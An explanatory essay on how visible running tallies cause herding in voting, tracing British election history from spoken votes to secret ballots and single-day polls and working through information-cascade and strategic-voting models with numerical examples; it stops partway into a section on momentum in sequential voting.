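# Herding and ballot privacy in voting: how visible tallies change later votes and what secrecy does about it

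## What can a voter see before voting, and what does a secret ballot hide?

In elections, committee meetings and online polls, people often vote at different times, and later voters may know something about how earlier ones voted. Knowing this can lead them to pick the leading option because it is leading, not bother to vote, or wait until they can see how close the contest is. Later voters are *herding* when they choose the leading option more often because they saw it leading, whatever their reason for following it. A secret ballot does not by itself prevent herding, because it hides how each person voted but may leave the running tally visible.

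Voting rules can show or hide three things separately: the individual ballot (how a particular person voted), the *running tally* (the count of votes so far while voting is still open), and the final count after voting closes.

When ballots are visible, other people can put pressure on voters, even those who don't know how anyone else has voted. A landlord can reward or evict a tenant for his vote, and neighbours can think better or worse of him. A tally shown during voting can sway someone even if her own ballot stays secret. If 400 people have chosen one option and 100 the other, she learns that many people had some reason to prefer the first, which may be evidence in its favour. She also learns that it is winning, which matters if she likes to be on the winning side or doubts that a hopeless vote is worth the trip. The final count comes too late to sway anyone in the same poll, but it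 can reveal individual votes, as it does when all ten members of a committee vote yes.

*Ballot secrecy* means that nobody can learn how a particular person voted. *Tally secrecy* means that nobody can learn any part of the count before voting closes. A poll can have one without the other. British parliamentary elections had neither until 1872, then ballot secrecy without full tally secrecy until 1918. Since then they have had both, with small exceptions.

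### Spoken votes and posted totals

Roughly 3 per cent of the British population had the vote before the Reform Act of 1832, according to *Hoarse Throats and Sore Heads* (Crook and Crook, 2022). People without the vote could still come and watch. The returning officer, who ran the constituency's election, first asked for a show of hands and held a poll if the result was in doubt. *What's Wrong with the Old Practice of Open Voting* (Corfield, 2015) describes how each elector walked up to a booth, stated his qualification and called out his vote. A clerk wrote down the name and the choice while the candidates' agents looked on. John Stuart Mill defended open voting, arguing that an elector held his vote in trust for everybody and ought to answer for it.

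A voter often had to answer for his vote to his landlord, his employer or his customers. Clerks' records went into poll books, which listed every elector with his vote, and printers sold many of them to the public. Some of these books were openly meant to punish. Green, in *Poll Books*, quotes the losing candidate at Banbury in 1835, who promised to publish a "black book" so that every farmer would know "with whom he ought or ought not to deal". Party agents used the same lists for canvassing, rewarding friends and putting pressure on opponents. They also took them to the registration courts, which settled who was entitled to vote, and tried to get known opponents struck off. Salmon (2015), in *Predicting the polls*, points out that both parties might challenge a man with a record of switching sides. Crowds could also attack voters. At Boston in Lincolnshire in 1831, one elector waved his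 hat in defiance at the people abusing him, and they knocked him down and beat him.

The running tally was just as public. Officials declared interim totals from the hustings (the election platform), and printers sold sheets called the "state of the poll", which listed each candidate's votes so far. Green compares them to the penny score sheets at a cricket match. The sheets usually came out at the end of each day's voting, and sometimes every hour. Since a poll could stay open for days, people had plenty of time to react to the totals. The extreme case in History Today's *The End of Britain's Weeks-Long General Elections* is the Westminster election of 1784, which took 47 days and led Parliament to impose a limit of 15. Parliament later cut the limit to one day, in the boroughs (the towns with their own members) in 1835 and in the counties in 1853.

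Visible running totals and spoken votes could work together to support vote buying. In a close contest, an elector who held out until the last moments might find his vote worth £100 or more, according to History Today's *Voting Before the Secret Ballot*. The running totals showed everyone that a handful of votes would settle the seat, which drove up the price. Without them, a candidate would not know whether the last few votes were worth buying. Because votes were spoken aloud, the buyer could also hear whether the seller kept the bargain, which a secret ballot would prevent.

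### Secret ballots and staggered results

The Ballot Act of 1872 took the second course. Voters now marked a printed paper in a screened compartment, folded it and dropped it into a box. The year before, the Liberal minister W. E. Forster had made the case in commercial terms. The Spectator of 1 July 1871 reported him as saying that the surest way to stop a trade was to "render the delivery of the goods uncertain".

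The first parliamentary contest under the Ballot Act of 1872 was a by-election at Pontefract in Yorkshire on 15 August that year. Election agents came from all over the country to watch. The town was quiet, and nobody alleged bribery. But Rix (2013), in *'Watched with considerable curiosity'*, reports that the boards at one polling station fitted so badly that voters could see between the compartments. Of the 1,236 people who voted, 199 were illiterate and had to tell election officials their choice, after the officials had cleared the room of other voters and even policemen. The ballot was also "not absolutely secret", in a phrase quoted in Irish Legal News' *The Ballot Act of 1872*, because numbers on the papers were deliberately included so that an elector could be matched with a vote if somebody challenged the result by petition.

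Forster's argument proved half right. A candidate could no longer check how a man had voted, but he could still see whether the man had turned up. Candidates moved from buying votes to buying turnout with lavish meals and entertainment. Some landlords barred certain tenants from voting at all. Others punished whole villages that had failed to support their candidate, which they could do without knowing how any one person had voted. According to History Today, serious improvement came only with a broader law against corrupt practices in 1883.

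At Pontefract the mayor announced the result four hours after the poll closed, and until then there was no official total for anyone to follow. Within a single constituency, then, the secret ballot did bring tally secrecy along with it. A general election was another matter. Each returning officer chose the polling day for his own constituency, so some places voted when others had already declared. The sequence could run for weeks. In a debate shortly before the First World War, which appears in Hansard's *Parliamentary Elections Polling Day Bill*, the MP Arthur Ponsonby counted from 8 January to 8 February for the election of 1906 and from 10 January to 10 February for the first of the two elections of 1910. (He counted from the dissolution of Parliament to the last declaration, so the polling itself took less time than that.)

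Members of Parliament were sure that early results affected later voters, but they disagreed about how. Sir Harry Verney, who had introduced the bill to put all the polls on one day, said that the previous week's results elsewhere did perhaps as much as anything to decide an evenly balanced seat. Ponsonby, who seconded him, thought most people expected a rush to the winning side, but those who had studied the question told him that the side losing nationally tended to rally. He also said that a returning officer in charge of several constituencies could abuse the staggered polls by putting a safe seat first to influence a doubtful one, and he believed that this had happened.

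Late voters could also lose interest. The Spectator complained on 13 April 1895 that later constituencies often voted when the national result was practically decided, and that their electors then cared little about it or cared only for local reasons. Captain Jessel, who opposed Verney's bill, argued nearly the opposite. He blamed single-day polling for dull elections, and contrasted British turnouts of 80 to 95 per cent with France, where everyone voted on one day and three million of the ten million electors did not vote. The two countries differed in so many other ways that the comparison proves little. None of these speakers offered a measurement of how much earlier results had changed later votes.

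The reform was due in large part to other concerns. Business owners disliked the long disruption to trade. An elector who qualified in several places could vote in each of them, and a month of polling gave him time to travel; Verney suspected that this was his opponents' real reason for resisting a single day. But the debate of 26 November 1917 (Hansard, 1917) shows that some members clearly understood that published results could influence later votes. An MP named Nield wanted the boroughs to vote on one day and the counties two days later, because he doubted that there were enough trained staff to run every poll at once. To meet the objection that the counties would follow the boroughs, he proposed withholding the borough results until the counties had voted. That would have kept the tally secret without a common polling day. The Home Secretary, Sir George Cave, declined, mainly because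 a conference on electoral reform under the Speaker of the House had already settled on a single day and he did not want to reopen that agreement.

So the 1918 law changed the timing of polling instead. The rule in Hansard (1918) set polling in every constituency for the ninth day after nominations, and that year's general election was the first held in one day.

People who have just voted are still free to tell a pollster what they did, so in 2000 Parliament added a section to the *Representation of the People Act 1983*. Before the poll closes, nobody may publish a statement about how people have voted, or a forecast of the result, that is based on what voters said after voting. The penalty is a fine or up to six months in prison. The ban does not cover opinion polls of people who have yet to vote, which can also show who is leading, although they report intentions rather than votes.

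### Who can see what, and when

The British cases cover only some of the possible combinations. Online polls often show a live tally, and so do many votes in a *decentralized autonomous organization* (DAO). A DAO runs itself by votes recorded on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and usually weights each vote by the number of digital tokens the voter holds. Some DAOs use *shielded voting*, which encrypts each vote until the poll closes and then reveals it.

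| Regime | Who can see how one person voted | What a late voter can see of the count | What comes out after the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken public voting (Britain before 1872) | Everyone present, at once; later, any reader of the poll book | Running totals for the constituency | The count, and often a list of names and votes |
| Secret ballots with staggered results (British general elections, 1872 to 1918) | Nobody, unless a petition leads to tracing | Nothing from her own constituency; full results from those that have declared | The count in each constituency, while others are still to vote |
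| Open online poll | Varies: perhaps only the site's operator; in many DAO votes, everyone, by account | The live score | The final count |
| Shielded voting | Nobody during the poll; afterwards everyone, by account | Nothing | The count and the individual votes |
| Secret ballots counted after the close (British general elections from 1918) | Nobody, unless a petition leads to tracing | Nothing | The count in each constituency |

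Shielded voting is nearly the reverse of the Victorian arrangement. It hides the running tally from late voters but reveals each account's choice to everyone after the poll closes. This protects against herding during the poll but does not stop a large token holder from later rewarding or punishing people for their votes.

In *simultaneous voting*, nobody knows how anyone else has voted when making their choice, even if they cast their ballots at different times. For example, two people who vote early in the morning and in the last hour of a modern British polling day vote simultaneously in this sense. In *sequential voting*, later voters know some or all of the earlier votes.

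### Signals, interests and pivotal votes

A vote is *pivotal* if it changes the outcome, as the ninth vote does when a committee of nine has split four to four. Such votes are rare in large electorates. In the City of London in 1784, John Sawbridge beat Richard Atkinson to fourth place and a seat by 2,823 votes to 2,816, according to Green's figures. Even there, no single elector could have reversed the result by voting differently. A running tally helps a late voter judge how likely her vote is to be pivotal, which she would otherwise have to guess.

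What else she can learn from a tally depends on why voters disagree. Voters have *conflicting preferences* if they would still disagree if they all knew the same facts. For example, a landowner who profits from high corn prices and a mill hand who has to buy bread want different laws. In *common-interest voting*, everyone wants the correct outcome and voters differ only in their information, as when all the jurors want to convict the defendant if he is guilty and acquit him if he is not. Most real elections involve both.

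This information often comes as a *private signal*, a piece of imperfect evidence about the better option that only one voter has. For example, a juror who knows the street where the crime took place doubts that the witness could have made out a face from that window. The other jurors share her goal, and each of them may have noticed something she missed, so if four of them have already said "guilty", she has some reason to distrust her own doubt. When preferences conflict, the mill hand mostly learns from a tally how many people want something else, which gives him no reason to want it himself.

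## Why would a voter follow earlier votes against her own evidence?

If a juror who doubts the witness votes "guilty" because four others already have, the next juror hears five votes for "guilty" but learns nothing new about the case from the fifth.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently modeled how an *information cascade* can form. This is a run of choices in which each person rationally ignores a private signal because earlier choices outweigh it, so it can happen even if nobody is timid, lazy or fond of winners.

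### Why a lead of two is enough

Suppose a hospital committee has to choose between two drugs, A and B. One works better, and at the outset each drug is equally likely to be the better one. Every member has read a different small trial, which is her private signal. Each trial favours the better drug with probability q, which is more than one half, and the trials err independently. The members vote in a fixed order. Each member hears the earlier votes but not the reasons for them, and votes for the drug she thinks is more likely to be better.

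Let q be 0.7. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds. A trial favours A 70 per cent of the time if A is better and 30 per cent of the time if B is better. So a trial favouring A multiplies the odds on A by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and a trial favouring B divides them by 7/3. Opposite trials cancel, so only the difference between the two totals matters. If A is one trial ahead, the odds on it are 7 to 3, a probability of 70 per cent. If it is two ahead, they are 49 to 9, or 84.5 per cent.

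The first member votes as her trial suggests, so everyone can infer what it found. The second member does the same if her trial agrees with the first. If it disagrees, the two trials cancel out and she is undecided. In the version used here, an undecided voter follows her own trial, a rule Banerjee chose because it minimizes herding. The second member's vote therefore also reveals what her trial found.

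Suppose the first two members both voted for A and the third member's trial favours B. She knows of two trials for A and one for B, so the odds are 7 to 3 in favour of A, and she votes for A. She would also have voted for A if her trial had favoured it, so nobody can tell from her vote what her trial favoured. The fourth member therefore has only the first two trials and her own to go on, and she votes for A whatever her trial favours, as does everyone after her. If the first two members had split, their trials would have cancelled out and the third would have followed her own. A cascade begins as soon as one option leads by two votes.

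A late voter can work all this out from the lead alone. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that the difference between the two totals gives her the same information as the whole history of choices. A running tally without names is therefore enough to start a cascade. It also follows that a large lead is no better as evidence than a small one, so a voter who sees a count of 400 to 3 learns no more from it than one who saw 5 to 3.

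### How often the cascade is wrong

We can find the chance of a wrong cascade by taking the votes in pairs, starting from a tie. Both votes in a pair go to the better drug with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both go to the worse one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They split with probability 0.42, which restores the tie. A cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5 per cent. For any accuracy q, the formula is (1−q)²/(q² + (1−q)²).

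Each pair of votes has a 0.58 chance of starting a cascade, so one starts after 1/0.58 = 1.72 pairs on average, or about 3.4 votes. The chance that ten votes pass without a cascade is 0.42⁵, about 1.3 per cent.

The 15.5 per cent figure depends on the rule for ties. Bikhchandani and colleagues had undecided people toss a coin, and their formula gives a wrong cascade 24.7 per cent of the time. Under that rule, a second member whose trial disagrees with the first vote copies that vote half the time, and the third member cannot tell copying from real agreement. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a later survey, notes that a second member who slightly overrates her own evidence helps everyone after her, because she always votes by it instead of tossing the coin.

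The order in which people vote can matter more than their combined evidence. In Banerjee's example, 100 people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, and everyone initially thinks A has a 51 per cent chance of being better. Ninety-nine of them have private signals in favour of B, but the one whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person's signal cancels the first's, so she relies on A's slight initial advantage and goes there too. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined signals would have made it almost certain that B was better. If the second person had followed her own signal, everyone after her would have chosen B. Banerjee calls the harm she does to later people by ignoring it the "herd externality".

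### The same committee with a hidden tally

If the members cannot see any earlier votes, each of them votes by her own trial. A majority of five is then wrong when at least three trials are wrong:

- exactly three wrong: 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.1323
- exactly four wrong: 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.0284
- all five wrong: 0.3⁵ = 0.0024

These add up to 16.3 per cent. With a visible tally, there are also three ways for the majority of five to go wrong:

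- the first pair both vote for the worse drug: 0.09
- the first pair split and the second pair both vote for the worse drug: 0.42 × 0.09 = 0.0378
- both pairs split and the fifth member's trial is wrong: 0.42² × 0.3 = 0.0529

The total is 18.1 per cent, so hiding the tally makes only a small difference in a committee of five. For eleven members with a hidden tally, the chance that six or more trials are wrong is 7.8 per cent. With a visible tally, the chance of error is 0.09 × (1 + 0.42 + 0.42² + 0.42³ + 0.42⁴) + 0.42⁵ × 0.3, which is 15.7 per cent, about twice as much. The table extends the calculation to other sizes.

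| Members | Majority wrong, tally hidden | Majority wrong, tally visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| 11 | 7.8% | 15.7% |
| 21 | 2.6% | 15.5% |
| 101 | 0.001% | 15.5% |

With three members, hidden and visible tallies work equally well, because once the first two agree, the third cannot change the result. Adding more members keeps improving the decision if the tally is hidden, but soon makes almost no difference if it is visible.

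Seeing the tally helps the individual voter. The eleventh member votes for the better drug about 84 per cent of the time if she can see the count, and 70 per cent of the time if she can't. But the committee as a whole makes worse choices when every member looks at the count.

The gain from hiding the tally is an instance of *Condorcet's jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form. Suppose a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and each voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right, independently of the others. Then the chance of a correct majority rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For example, if each of 101 voters has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong, about 30 can be expected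 to be wrong, and the 51 needed for a wrong majority would be very unlikely.

The theorem assumes that votes are independent, but in a cascade later votes depend on earlier ones. The members of a committee of 101 with a visible tally have read 101 trials between them, but on average their decision is based on only about 3.4 of them. The difference between a hidden and a visible tally is greater when the evidence is weak. If each trial is right only 51 per cent of the time, a large enough committee with a hidden tally is still almost certain to choose correctly, while a cascade is wrong 48 per cent of the time.

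In this set-up, no use of visible votes could be more accurate than the hidden tally. Mossel and Tamuz (2014) show in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* that when signals are independent and equally accurate, no way of estimating the truth is more reliable than going with the majority of the signals. If everyone votes by her own trial, the count already follows that majority.

Hiding votes stops one vote from influencing another, but it does not guarantee independence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses, voters who have seen the same misleading evidence can still make the same mistake. Suppose that before the vote every member also reads a published trial that is right 71 per cent of the time. Anyone whose private trial disagrees will find the published one slightly stronger, so every member votes with it. The committee is then wrong 29 per cent of the time, however large it is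 and whether or not it hides the tally. If it has more than a few members, it makes a worse decision than it would have without the published trial, even though its members have more information.

### Hiding only the early votes

An alternative to hiding the count until the end is to hide it only from the first few voters. Banerjee shows that a large enough population can do better on average if the first few people choose without seeing anyone else's choice and the rest see all the earlier choices. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest something similar in their 1992 paper. In both cases, the early choices give later voters independent evidence.

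The idea also works in the committee of eleven if the first five members vote blind and the other six see the running tally. About 3.1 per cent of the time, the blind votes produce a lead of three or five for the wrong drug, and the rest of the committee follows it. If the blind votes split three to two, the sixth member still votes by her own trial. Wrong decisions after such a split add another 7.3 percentage points, so the total error is 10.4 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent when the tally is visible throughout and 7.8 per cent when there is no tally. Hiding five of the eleven votes gives about two thirds of the benefit of hiding them all.

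A group could also vote twice. In the model of *Making Consensus Tractable* (2010), voters see one another's choices after each round, and by the second round the chance that any given voter backs the better option approaches certainty as the group grows. In the committee of eleven, every member would vote with the first-round majority after seeing the count, and would then be right 92 per cent of the time instead of 70. The committee's decision would be no better than after the hidden first round, but its members would have good reason to agree with it.

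Where votes have to be visible, the voting order can limit herding. *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* (2020) describes cascades as a particular danger when the abler voters go first, but also lists the extra information that later jurors receive as an advantage of voting in turn. If everyone knows that the first member's evidence is right 71 per cent of the time and the others' 70 per cent, the later members all follow the first vote whatever their own evidence, and the decision rests on one member's evidence. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues mentions similar orders in some courts today, including those of the US Navy.

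### Why cascades break easily

A cascade that has run through a thousand votes still rests on a lead of two trials. If someone publishes another trial, as accurate as each member's own, and it favours the other drug, the lead falls to one. The next member whose own trial also favours the other drug then has evenly balanced evidence and votes by her own trial, so votes become informative again. Pressure to conform differs from a cascade because it grows with the number of followers. If people punish dissenters, each new follower makes dissent harder, whereas another follower adds nothing to a cascade's strength.

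A published trial can break a cascade without correcting it. If the cascade was wrong and the trial is right, later members have about a 59 per cent chance of settling on the better drug, provided they know when the trial came out. Otherwise the old cascade resumes. Repeated news is much more effective. In a numerical example with 75 per cent accurate signals and coin tosses for ties, Bikhchandani and colleagues put the chance of ending in the right cascade at 81 per cent without any public information. It rises to 86 per cent with an average of one public signal per thousand people, and to 98 per cent with ten.

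Elections benefit less from this fragility than markets or medicine do. A doctor can stop prescribing a treatment after learning that it is useless, but a vote usually stays in the count. Once 60 of 101 members have followed a wrong cascade, the other 41 may still lose even if they all see the mistake.

### What one very well-informed voter can do

So far we have assumed that every private signal is equally strong, but real voters' evidence varies, and occasionally a voter knows something close to decisive. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) analyses a more general model in which signals vary in strength. Signals are *bounded* if there is a limit to how far any of them can move a voter's belief, and *unbounded* if a voter may, with some small probability, receive evidence stronger than any given level. Permanent herds on the wrong choice can form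 when signals are bounded, but not when they are unbounded.

In an example of unbounded signals from the 2021 survey, each voter's signal is a number s between 0 and 1. High numbers are more likely if A is better (the density is 2s), and low numbers are more likely if B is better (the density is 2 − 2s). A signal of s multiplies the odds on A by s/(1 − s), which grows without limit as s approaches 1.

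Suppose that A is better but the votes so far have put the odds at 99 to 1 on B. A voter will now choose A only if her signal is above 0.99. That happens about 2 per cent of the time if A is better (1 − 0.99² = 0.0199), and only 0.01 per cent of the time if B is better (0.01² = 0.0001). Those who see her vote know how strong her evidence must have been, so they multiply the odds on A by 199. One dissenting vote has turned odds of 99 to 1 against A into roughly 2 to 1 in its favour. (A bare tally would not serve these voters as well, since a count of 50 to 1 does not show whether the dissenter voted first or last.)

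The survey's bounded example has densities of 1/2 + s and 3/2 − s, so no signal can multiply the odds by more than 3. Once the earlier votes outweigh the strongest possible signal, nobody will dissent. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* notes that, with only two possible states of the world, people can be sure of learning the truth in the long run only if signals are unbounded.

A correct herd can take a very long time to start. In an earlier version of their paper, Smith and Sørensen (1996) concluded that even when a correct herd is bound to start eventually, the average time until it does is infinite unless some signals reveal the truth outright. Later work by Hann-Caruthers, Martynov and Tamuz, which the 2021 survey reports, showed that the average time can be finite or infinite, depending on how rare the very strong signals are. No data could show whether extremely strong signals are extremely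 rare or do not exist, but the difference hardly matters in an election that closes at a fixed time.

### A diner's reward and a voter's

Bikhchandani and colleagues applied the model to American presidential primaries, in which states vote on different dates. They quote the political scientist Larry Bartels on how later voters reason: "25,000 solid New Hampshirites (probably) can't be too far wrong". They also cite studies in which good poll results led people to rate a candidate more warmly. Someone who backs the front-runner only to avoid wasting a vote has no reason to like him more, so the warmer ratings suggest that people took the results as evidence of his quality. The ratings count against the wasted-vote explanation, but they do not rule out that people simply warm to winners.

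Conflicting preferences also make earlier votes harder to interpret. Smith and Sørensen found that when people want different things, learning can stall without a herd forming. Beliefs settle at a point where the history of choices no longer favours either conclusion, and people of each type keep splitting between the two options indefinitely. A late voter may then see thousands of votes and be unable to tell how much they reflect what people know and how much they reflect what people want. Mossel and Tamuz think the whole family of models has "very limited implication towards real life" and can serve at most as allegories.

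The main difficulty with voting is that a voter is not rewarded for her own choice. A diner who follows the crowd to the better restaurant gets a better dinner, whatever anyone else does. Banerjee likewise assumes that each person receives the full return on her own choice. A committee member gets no such return on her vote, because the patients will receive whichever drug the majority picks. If she cares about them, and not about having voted correctly herself, she should consider how her vote affects the result, and it can change the result only when it is pivotal. The error rates for the visible tally therefore describe members who each try to be right individually. In Rhim and Goyal's voting model (*Keep Ballots Secret*, 2012), where only the group's decision counts, a member does best by voting as if she had not seen the earlier votes.

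## Can strategic voters see earlier votes and still use their own evidence?

A *strategic* voter cares about the result, not about having picked the right option. She therefore asks when her vote would change the result, and votes as if she were in that situation. This can lead her to vote against the option she thinks is probably better.

Take the committee of five again, in which each member's trial is right 70 per cent of the time. The first two members have voted for drug A, and the third member's trial favours B. If she only wanted her own vote to be right, she would vote for A, which is 70 per cent likely to be better. But her vote changes the result only if the fourth and fifth members both vote for B, because otherwise A wins whatever she does. If everyone else votes by their own trials, that happens only when the first two trials favour A and the last two favour B. Those four cancel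 out, and her own trial makes B 70 per cent likely to be better, so she should vote for B.

Her evidence gives only a 21 per cent chance that the last two trials favour B. She can still safely assume that they do, because her vote makes no difference if they don't.

The fourth member can reason in the same way. With the count at 2–1, her vote matters only if the fifth member votes for B, in which case the other four trials again cancel out. So all five members can see every earlier vote and still vote by their own trials. The committee is then wrong 16.3 per cent of the time, as with a hidden tally, rather than 18.1 per cent. The difference comes entirely from votes that start 2–0. Using the last three trials makes the committee right when the first two are wrong and the last three right (3.1 per cent of the time), and wrong when the first two are right and the last three wrong (1.3 per cent).

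### Why the order of voting may not matter

Dekel and Piccione (2000) proved a general version of this in *Sequential Voting Procedures in Symmetric Binary Elections*. Their result concerns *equilibria*, which are patterns of voting in which nobody could do better by changing only her own behaviour. It applies when a proposal needs a fixed number of votes. If there is an equilibrium in which nobody sees any other vote and everyone follows the same rule, and that rule uses the private signal, then the same rule is still an equilibrium when members vote one at a time, in batches or in any other order, with all earlier votes visible.

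A strategic voter who can't see the tally already votes as if the others had split at the point where her vote decides, which is 2–2 in the committee of five. If she can see the earlier votes, all she learns about that split is who is on which side, which doesn't help her when the members are equally well informed. Late voters then know more about which drug is better, but they have learned nothing useful about the one case in which their votes count.

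The theorem covers common-interest voting and some conflicts of interest. Voters may value the proposal differently and their signals may be correlated, as long as nobody is known in advance to have better evidence or different leanings. The theorem also allows for known partisans, who always vote the same way, if the remaining voters are alike. It generally fails with three or more options, because a vote can then break different ties (between A and B, or between B and C), and later voters can tell from the early votes which tie is likely.

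The result is stronger when the rule requires unanimity. A juror's vote to convict can matter only if all the others vote to convict, so she has to assume that they do when deciding how to vote. If she has already heard eleven "guilty" votes, she knows this instead of assuming it. Dekel and Piccione showed that, apart from some degenerate cases, every equilibrium of a unanimous vote is the same in any voting order, even if the jurors are unequal.

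Their work also shows that a run of identical votes need not mean a harmful cascade. Suppose the committee of five needs four votes to approve a drug that is equally likely to be good or bad, and the two mistakes are equally costly. If all five vote by their own trials, they are wrong 25.1 per cent of the time, mostly because they reject good drugs. If one member always votes yes, the committee in effect needs three votes from the other four, and the error falls to 21.6 per cent. A visible vote can produce exactly the same results if everyone votes by her own trial until there are three yes votes, and yes from then on. The later members then join the majority whatever their evidence, yet the committee decides no worse than it could in a secret vote.

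### How the two effects cancel

Rhim and Goyal reached a similar conclusion with graded evidence, such as a test reading that can be slightly or strongly suspicious. They asked how strong a voter's evidence should be before she votes for an option, and how this threshold should change after she sees other votes.

Suppose five doctors decide by majority whether a patient is sick. Each takes a reading that averages 0 in healthy patients and 1 in sick ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the tally is hidden, each doctor should vote "sick" when her reading is above 0.5, and she will be wrong about 31 per cent of the time.

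Now the first doctor votes "healthy" and the second hears it. Two things have changed for her:

- The odds that the patient is healthy have gone from even to 2.24 to 1. If she cared only about being right herself, she would now want a reading above 1.31 before voting "sick".
- A verdict of "sick" now needs three of the four remaining votes. Her vote matters only if two of the other three doctors vote "sick" and one votes "healthy", which would be evidence that the patient is sick.

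The second change brings her threshold back down to exactly 0.5. This is no accident of the numbers. Write α for the chance that a doctor calls a healthy patient sick, and β for the chance that she calls a sick patient healthy. With a hidden tally, a doctor's vote matters when the other four split 2–2. She should vote "sick" if her reading is more likely in a sick patient than in a healthy one by at least this factor:

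(odds on healthy) × α²(1−α)² / [β²(1−β)²]

One vote of "healthy" multiplies the odds on healthy by (1−α)/β. But she is now pivotal only if exactly one further vote is "healthy", so the fraction loses one factor of (1−α)/β and the product stays the same. Rhim and Goyal extend the argument by induction to groups of any size and to any number of votes needed.

In their account, a voter should hesitate to make later members' votes irrelevant. If one option already has many votes, another vote for it brings the decision closer and leaves less room for unused evidence. They also explain the result in terms of information, since each vote can pass on one bit about the voter's own evidence, and a voter who partly copies someone else passes on less.

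Seeing only some of the earlier votes doesn't help either. Rhim and Goyal (2014), in *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion*, compare three teams, which see all, some or none of the earlier votes. A team that sees more can copy a team that sees less by ignoring the extra votes, so it can do at least as well. Since the teams that see all and none do equally well, the team that sees some must match them. The team with secret ballots achieves this result with the least effort. A doctor who hears only the previous vote would have to consider everything the earlier doctors might have done, and would end up with the same threshold as with a secret ballot.

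The cancellation is exact only if all voters have equally good, independent evidence, agree on how bad each kind of mistake is, and have equally weighted votes. The proof also assumes that the first voter uses the same threshold whether or not others will see her vote. This is plausible because she has no earlier votes to react to, but Rhim and Goyal proved it only for two voters and checked it numerically for up to nine.

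People may not behave like this. Rhim and Goyal suspect that most would notice what earlier votes imply about the patient but not about the votes still needed. If so, they would follow earlier votes too readily, and making votes visible would do harm.

### Unequal voters and the best order

If some voters are known to be better informed than others, it does help to know who voted which way. Suppose that three members have evidence that is right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time. If they vote secretly, each by her own evidence, the majority is right 79.2 per cent of the time, because the two weaker members can outvote the expert. If the expert votes first and the others copy her, they are right 90 per cent of the time. Their herding corrects a voting rule that gives all three the same weight. (They could do as well in secret if one of the weaker members always voted for A and the other always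 for B, leaving the choice to the expert, but they would have to agree on this beforehand.)

When evidence is graded, perhaps no such arrangement is good enough. In their 2014 paper, Rhim and Goyal computed the best possible strategies for three voters whose readings had noise with variances of 0.25, 1 and 2.25. Under majority rule, visible votes did strictly better than secret ones in every voting order. The best order put the second most accurate voter first, and the same was true with four voters when two votes were needed. Rhim and Goyal had no general explanation for this pattern. Under unanimity, neither order nor visibility mattered.

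If the last two of three voters are strategic, the order in which they vote does not matter either. Once the first has voted for A, B can win only if both of the others vote for it, so those two are in effect voting under a unanimity rule.

Voting order does matter for voters who want to be right individually, for example because their reputations depend on it. *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries* proves that, for three such jurors whose evidence varies in strength, the juror of median ability should vote first, then the most able, then the least able. The others may copy the most able juror if she goes first, and the first two may settle the verdict before her turn if she goes last. In simulations with five and seven jurors, a similar order worked very well, with the median juror voting first, then the more able jurors in ascending order of ability, then the rest in descending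 order.

Suppose three jurors vote in turn, and their evidence is right 71, 70 and 70 per cent of the time. If the most accurate juror votes first, they reach the right verdict only 71 per cent of the time. If she votes second, every vote needed to decide the verdict reflects that juror's own evidence, and they reach the right verdict 78.8 per cent of the time.

The same work casts some doubt on the Sanhedrin's practice of hearing junior judges first. With three jurors and graded evidence, voting in descending order of ability is always more reliable than ascending order, unless all are equally able. But ascending order can be better when each piece of evidence simply points one way or the other. In the example of jurors who are right 71, 70 and 70 per cent of the time, it reaches the correct verdict 78.8 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for descending order. The model also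 leaves out juniors' fear of contradicting their seniors, which is a separate reason for letting them speak first.

A secret vote is more reliable when such jurors have similar abilities, but an open vote in the best order is better when their abilities differ enough. They could not improve on that open vote by using their evidence differently.

Visible votes can help even equally able voters if one of them may find something decisive. In an example from Dekel and Piccione, three people vote on a proposal that needs two votes and could be good, slightly harmful or disastrous. Each sees a good, middling or bad signal, and a bad one never occurs if the proposal is good. In a visible vote, the first voter can reserve her no vote for a bad signal, so the other two know to reject the proposal if she votes no. If she votes yes, they vote yes only on good signals. The best secret arrangement uses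 the same rules for yes votes, but it sometimes passes a harmful proposal because the other two cannot know that the first saw a bad signal.

They also give an odder example, in which a proposal needs two of three votes but is worth passing only if all three signals are good. The first voter votes no if her signal is good and yes if it is bad. If she votes yes, the others both vote no, and the proposal fails. If she votes no, the others vote by their own signals, and the proposal passes only if both are good. Her vote is a code for her signal, and no secret vote could achieve the same result. Rhim and Goyal's model rules out such codes, because each of their voters supports an option only when her evidence for it is strong enough.

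### Why herding can also be an equilibrium

Strategic voters may still herd. Dekel and Piccione proved that ignoring earlier votes is one equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. Ali and Kartik (2006), in *A Theory of Momentum in Sequential Voting*, point out that people have sometimes misread the theorem as ruling out herding. A voter can ignore earlier votes only if she expects the voters after her to ignore them too.

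Their model has two kinds of voters. *Neutrals* want the better option to win, and *partisans* want their own favourite to win whatever its merits. Nobody knows which kind anyone else is. In the equilibrium Ali and Kartik describe, each neutral votes for the option she thinks is better, given her own signal and the votes so far.

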